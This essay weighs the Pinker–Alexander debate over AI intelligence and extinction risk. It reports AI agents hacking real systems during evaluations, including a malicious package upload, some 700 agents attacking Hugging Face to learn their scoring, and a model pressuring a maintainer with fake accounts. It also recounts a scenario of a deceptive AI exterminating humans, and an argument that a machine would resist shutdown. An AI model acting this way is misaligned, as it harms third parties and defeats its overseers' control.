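The evidence from AI is better, but skills would improve together from GPT-2 to GPT-6 even if they were unrelated, as long as developers worked on all of them. Cars have become faster, safer and more economical since 1970 without a general factor of car quality causing it. Developers' work on each skill can't explain improvement in skills that nobody trained. If enlarging a model and giving it more text makes it better at both sonnets and forecasting, those skills share a cause. Pinker told Aaronson that *g* describes differences among people without explaining how anyone thinks. The same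 is true of a general factor in AI, but Alexander is predicting what the machines will be able to do, and a reliable correlation is enough for that.

Pinker answered Alexander at length in November 2026 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which returned to the nature of intelligence. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, a fictional Rand gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" and takes off half a point for needing fifty pages. She also asks of Alexander's smarter-than-human machine, "Smarter at what?" Alexander could reasonably answer that it will be smarter at research, programming, planning and persuasion, and that this is enough to make it dangerous.

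### Knowledge and the pace of experiments

Deutsch objected least to the third premise. Pinker repeated to Walker his argument from *Enlightenment Now* that the pace of events in the world limits how fast a machine can gain knowledge. Learning whether a treatment works requires a randomised trial, and a faster computer doesn't make patients recover faster. Deutsch agreed and called runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because a machine will have to do experiments to improve its hardware.

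This is a good argument against an overnight explosion of knowledge in medicine or chip-making. It is weaker in fields such as mathematics, which needs no laboratory, and software, which a program can test in seconds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Proving the theorem added new knowledge without requiring any observations.

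Even in the experimental sciences, how much a researcher learns from each trial depends on thinking. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments, runs several at once and notices what others missed in published results. A five-year trial would still take five years, so a machine would not know everything. But human scientists face the same limit, so it does not mean that a machine will never be better at science than they are.

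### What Pinker predicted

Alexander accuses Pinker of believing, at each stage of the GPT series, that AI was unlikely to get more intelligent than it already was. He cites statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023.

Alexander traces the first to the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Pinker was sceptical then about where AI was heading, though not about whether machines could think in principle.

The 2022 forecast is more specific, and concerns mistakes such as GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to get past such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed they would not. This fits Aaronson's recollection, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 could add the trophies, so if Pinker's guess was about mistakes of this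 kind, it was proved wrong within a year. But that doesn't settle what Aaronson describes as the main question of the debate, which is whether such models could, in the limit, do all the intellectual work that humans do.

Alexander's treatment of the 2023 statement is unfair, because Pinker expected AI to keep improving. Alexander quotes him as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially" above a graph of AI's progress since then, but the sentence in the Harvard Gazette continues "but it will improve." The interviewer had asked what would happen if these systems got "potentially exponentially better", and Pinker was rejecting the word "exponentially". Elsewhere in the interview he said that human feedback would reduce blunders but never eliminate them, and that artificial minds can digest large amounts of information better than people can.

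Pinker's remaining doubt, about exponential growth, has held up badly. The evaluation group METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled repeatedly at fairly regular intervals, which is exponential growth. Pinker could fairly object that this is only one measure, since scores on an exam with a top mark of 100 can't grow exponentially for long. But because he denies that intelligence is a quantity, he has to let people judge his forecast by particular measures, and it failed on the best-known one.

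AI progressed in mathematics even faster than he can have expected. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about sixteen months later. Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

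Pinker also said in the Gazette interview that we have, and probably always will have, devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others. This forecast still holds at the end of 2026, but it is very hard to refute, since it would remain true of a machine that outdid every scientist, lawyer and general but could not tie a shoelace. Alexander accepts that progress will level off some day, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level, and neither Pinker's mechanisms nor his remarks about IQ provide one.

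### Jagged intelligence

By 2026 researchers and journalists were using the term "jagged intelligence" for the pattern Pinker expected, in which a system does excellently on some problems and fails surprisingly on others that look similar. Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review that this confuses people because a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, and in AI it often doesn't. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. In his 2026 letter to Alexander, Pinker treats such uneven ability as the normal condition of intelligence, writing that any intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others".

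The Irish Times reported that AI is advancing rapidly in mathematics and computer programming but struggling to make headway in other areas. This is probably partly because a computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model try a problem millions of times and reinforce whatever passes. No program can check in the same way whether a report has found the important point. Jobs also mix many skills, so a model that is superb at most of them can still produce poor work because of the rest.

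The jaggedness of AI, meaning its uneven ability across tasks, supports Pinker against anyone who interprets an AI's exam results as they would a student's. A student who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly summarise a spreadsheet, and employers routinely rely on such inferences. If an AI proves the theorem, they still have to test whether it can summarise the spreadsheet.

Mitchell's finding is compatible with Alexander's general factor. Alexander compares models with one another and finds that the newer ones are better at nearly everything, while Mitchell compares the skills of a single model and finds that they are out of proportion by human standards. If every skill improves from one generation to the next, including the weak ones, a model's skills can stay as uneven as before while more of them exceed the human level. Models were once weak at the trophy problem, for example.

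Human abilities would also look uneven if the tests were built around what machines do well. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head or recall a page after one reading, yet no one concludes that human intelligence is confined to a few narrow problems. How much a weakness matters in a model depends on its use. An employer who wants to replace an analyst needs a model with no serious gaps in an analyst's work, while a model used to break into computer systems needs only the skills for that task.

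## Whether language models changed Pinker's view of AI risk

Language models changed Pinker's mind about what neural networks can do, but they have hardly changed his view on whether AI will exterminate humanity. People who argue about "AI risk" often conflate three dangers: criminals can misuse AI and careless users can trust its mistakes; developers can lose control of a system, so that it does things they never wanted and cannot promptly stop; and AI might kill everyone. Evidence of one danger is not necessarily evidence of another. For example, a chatbot used for fraud may be fully under its user's control, and a program that escapes control may only crash a few servers. Pinker has long accepted that misuse and error are real problems, and has long thought extinction far-fetched. The evidence about loss of control has changed the most.

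### Statements in 2023

In the February 2023 Gazette interview, Pinker said people fear a new technology because they imagine the worst it could do and leave out the countermeasures others will take. He expected readers to become sceptical of machine-written text and institutions to adopt rules like Harvard's honor code, and he thought engineers might find ways to watermark or detect a model's output. He also expected people to keep wanting work by human authors.

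In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that caught only 26% of AI-written text in its own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). The company withdrew it that July. But Pinker's general argument doesn't depend on detection or any other single remedy, because a university that fails to catch cheats one year can change its exams the next. The argument is much weaker for a disaster that would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

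Pinker was blunter in a private email discussion with Hanania in March 2023, prompted by Hanania's article on the diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania wrote that talking to Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his own views quite a bit. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted a passage in which Pinker complained that people who predict doom pile one dubious assumption on another, which "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". He called this an occupational hazard of a community that distinguishes itself by brainpower.

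The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps it is about 11%. But even 11% would be alarming, and a catastrophe could happen in more than one way. If there are five independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't show that the risk is small, and Pinker needs to show which steps are unlikely. He added that such arguments ignore the countless nuisances of the real world. Those nuisances would hamper engineers' plans for controlling an AI as well as the AI's plans for conquest.

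In the dialogue with Deutsch, Pinker again treated goals as separate from intelligence and AI as a tool that people design for their own purposes. Deutsch doesn't think an AGI could be a tool. In his view, anything that can create new knowledge without limit can also criticise and change its own goals, so an AGI would be a person, and forcing it to obey would be slavery. He thinks people could bring it up much as they bring up children, so he does not conclude that it would be hostile.

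The AI agents of 2026 fall between the two descriptions. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, with access to, for example, a web browser or a command line, so that it can work on a task for hours. The user sets the goal, as with a tool, but the model chooses the steps, and a step may cause harm that neither the user nor the developer intended.

The dialogue also dealt with probabilities of doom. Deutsch rejects them altogether, because the future of AI depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. Pinker can't easily go that far, because in *Rationality* (2021) he defended Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and so can assign one to an event that could happen only once. His objection has to be that these particular numbers rest on too little evidence.

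In December 2023, Pinker mentioned to Quillette that ChatGPT's error about Hillary Clinton had been corrected. The correction was a small example of the testing he had been counting on since *Enlightenment Now*.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous often enough, and should defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, at any time. He also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

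Pinker declined in his open letter of 26 September. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and denied ever calling him names. But he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, such as the one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He thought that formal debates with an audience vote reward zingers, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions.

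In his reply of 6 October, Alexander agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth. He said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and duels were illegal in California. He then addressed the four arguments in Pinker's letter before discussing Pinker's honour.

Pinker's essay of 23 November opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander wrote with others at the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Pinker points out that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was then six weeks away. That is misleading, because 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, and the passage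 he quotes puts the extinction three years later. The scenario is also harder to dismiss than the paperclip story, because its AI understands what people want. Pinker's old answer, that an intelligent machine would not misread its instructions, therefore does not apply.

Four days after the essay appeared, Shermer (2026) released *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker about whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where estimates of the odds of extinction come from.

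### Goals that nobody chose

Pinker argues that engineers need not build a desire for dominance into machines. This reassurance assumes that a machine will have a dangerous goal only if somebody puts it there. According to Robbins, Alexander answers that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, had shown how this can happen. The researchers trained a program to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the right-hand end. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, even though the researchers had chosen a sensible goal and rewarded it correctly.

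Pinker could reply that the researchers did build the goal in, by always putting the coin in the same place. In that sense people build in every goal a machine has, but then the claim isn't reassuring, because they can build in a goal without knowing it.

A harmless goal can also lead to dangerous steps. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, which gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Money, computing power and access to other people's systems help with many tasks, so a machine might seek power as a means to something else, without any desire to dominate.

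### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 AI models broke into outside systems while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

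In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated the attack in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

As far as anyone knows, nobody had given these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. They were trying to do well on a test, and breaking in looked useful. So a model can adopt a harmful aim while pursuing another goal, even if nobody built that aim in. The same evidence supports what Pinker says about dominance, since the investigators found that the agents were reckless and interested in scores, but found no ambition to rule anyone.

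The tests called for hacking, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hold back, but an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that this explains only part of the behaviour. In one of the institute's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked no less often, as the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Pinker counts weighing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, but this model attacked even though it could often recognise the harm.

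The incidents are awkward for Pinker's faith in testing because they happened during tests. Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's replay, the sort of improvement he would predict. Their outputs also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

Such incidents have not made other sceptics fear doom. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discussed an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal and argued that the real danger is mundane and that the AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan also said that the doomers are wrong. Korman has a point, because a vulnerable website needs fixing whatever the intruder's motives. But most intruders are criminals or spies doing what they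 set out to do. The intruders at Hugging Face were a company's own agents doing something the company had not asked for, so the danger there involved a loss of control even if it was mundane.

To exterminate humanity, an AI would need a reason to do it, the means to kill people everywhere, and some way to stop them from noticing in time. None of the agents came near this, and the UK institute says its incident did no harm. Developers can lose control of a system for a while and then regain it. The break-ins don't show whether developers could regain control of a system much more capable than they are.

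### The odds of extinction

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at one in five and, elsewhere, at one in three. Robbins gives Alexander's figure as 25 to 30 percent and quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". Robbins also reports that Alexander defends the practice of calculating probabilities.

He also has some support among researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This is good evidence against the theory Alexander was attacking, that companies invented the danger to promote their products or keep out competitors,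 but it is weaker evidence about extinction. The question combined extinction with permanent loss of control, so a researcher who expected people to survive under machine rule could have given a high figure. Presenting papers on AI also does not make someone good at forecasting.

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, have been much less worried than experts on the subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the median expert put it at 3%. However, the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so, and they badly underestimated AI's progress. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome they had given only about a 2% chance.

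Pinker is right that none of these numbers is a measurement in the way an accident rate is. Alexander's estimates have varied by more than ten percentage points, as one would expect if they reflected his mood. But anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster has to assume something about its likelihood, even if they refuse to name a figure. If the chance were only 1%, the expected number of deaths would still be about 80 million, roughly as many as in the Second World War. To show that the danger deserves little attention, Pinker needs reasons to think it is far less likely than that, and his objection to false precision doesn't provide any.

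### Who would stop it

One of Pinker's reasons for not fearing AI is that it depends on people. Robbins reports that Pinker regards AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against apocalypse. Pinker made a similar argument in 2018, when he wrote that an AI without human cooperation would be a powerless brain in a vat. Alexander, however, expects people to hand control to AI themselves.

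AI does depend on people for now. An AI that killed everyone today would shut down when the power stations stopped, which rules out a sudden massacre by any AI that needs to keep running. But this protects people only as long as they are needed to run the power stations and are willing to turn off the machines. In *AI 2027*, people gradually lose this leverage to an AI that has been curing their diseases and making them rich. Pinker would have to explain why people would refuse those benefits, or how they would detect the AI's deception before it was too late.

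The two men are closer on policy. Robbins finds that both consider AI dangerous and want to regulate it, but not ban it. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they do, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability works well for misuse and error, since a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It can't deter a company from risking a loss many times larger than everything it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Limits on computing power would slow the development of more capable systems, including useful ones, before anyone knew whether they were dangerous.

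Their agreement about a ban may also be temporary. Robbins also reports that Alexander sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one in which humanity permanently bans minds smarter than its own. Alexander can therefore oppose a ban on AI now and favour one on superintelligence later. Pinker thinks that the dangers of AI are real but that doomerism may be counterproductive. He considers the idea of superintelligence incoherent, so he would presumably see a permanent ban on it as an example of counterproductive doomerism.

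### Whether AI can suffer

Pinker and Alexander disagree most about whether people owe anything to AI. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern for the suffering of AI "depraved". Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside a model, a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to pain, and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthesia.

The vector is weak evidence of suffering. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a pattern of activity for Texas, and a model that has read millions of descriptions of pain would probably have one for pain whether or not it felt any. The comparison with infants is also imperfect. Infants have nervous systems like those of adults and cry when something hurts them, so surgeons had good evidence of their pain and ignored it. Even a language model's complaints may be imitations of human ones.

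Still, "depraved" is too strong a word for someone who accepts that machines could, in principle, think. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker also treated subjective experience as a mystery that human beings may never solve. If he is right, he cannot be certain which machines lack it. He could still argue that people who certainly suffer should come first.
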